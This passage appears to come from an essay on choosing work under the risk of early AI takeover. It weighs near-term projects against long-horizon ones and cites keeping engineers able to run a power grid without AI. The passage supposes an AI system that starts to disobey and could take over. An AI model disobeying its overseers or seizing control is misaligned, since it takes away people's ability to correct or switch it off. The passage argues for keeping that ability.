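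For someone choosing what to work on, a high risk of early takeover counts most heavily against projects that would take decades and mainly benefit the distant future. It counts much less against changing how much weight a feed gives angry replies or checking a hospital's figures, because that work helps people within months. Some work would help against both dangers. For example, keeping engineers able to run a power grid without AI makes it easier to switch off a system that has started to disobey, and keeps their employer from depending on a system it might later want to replace.
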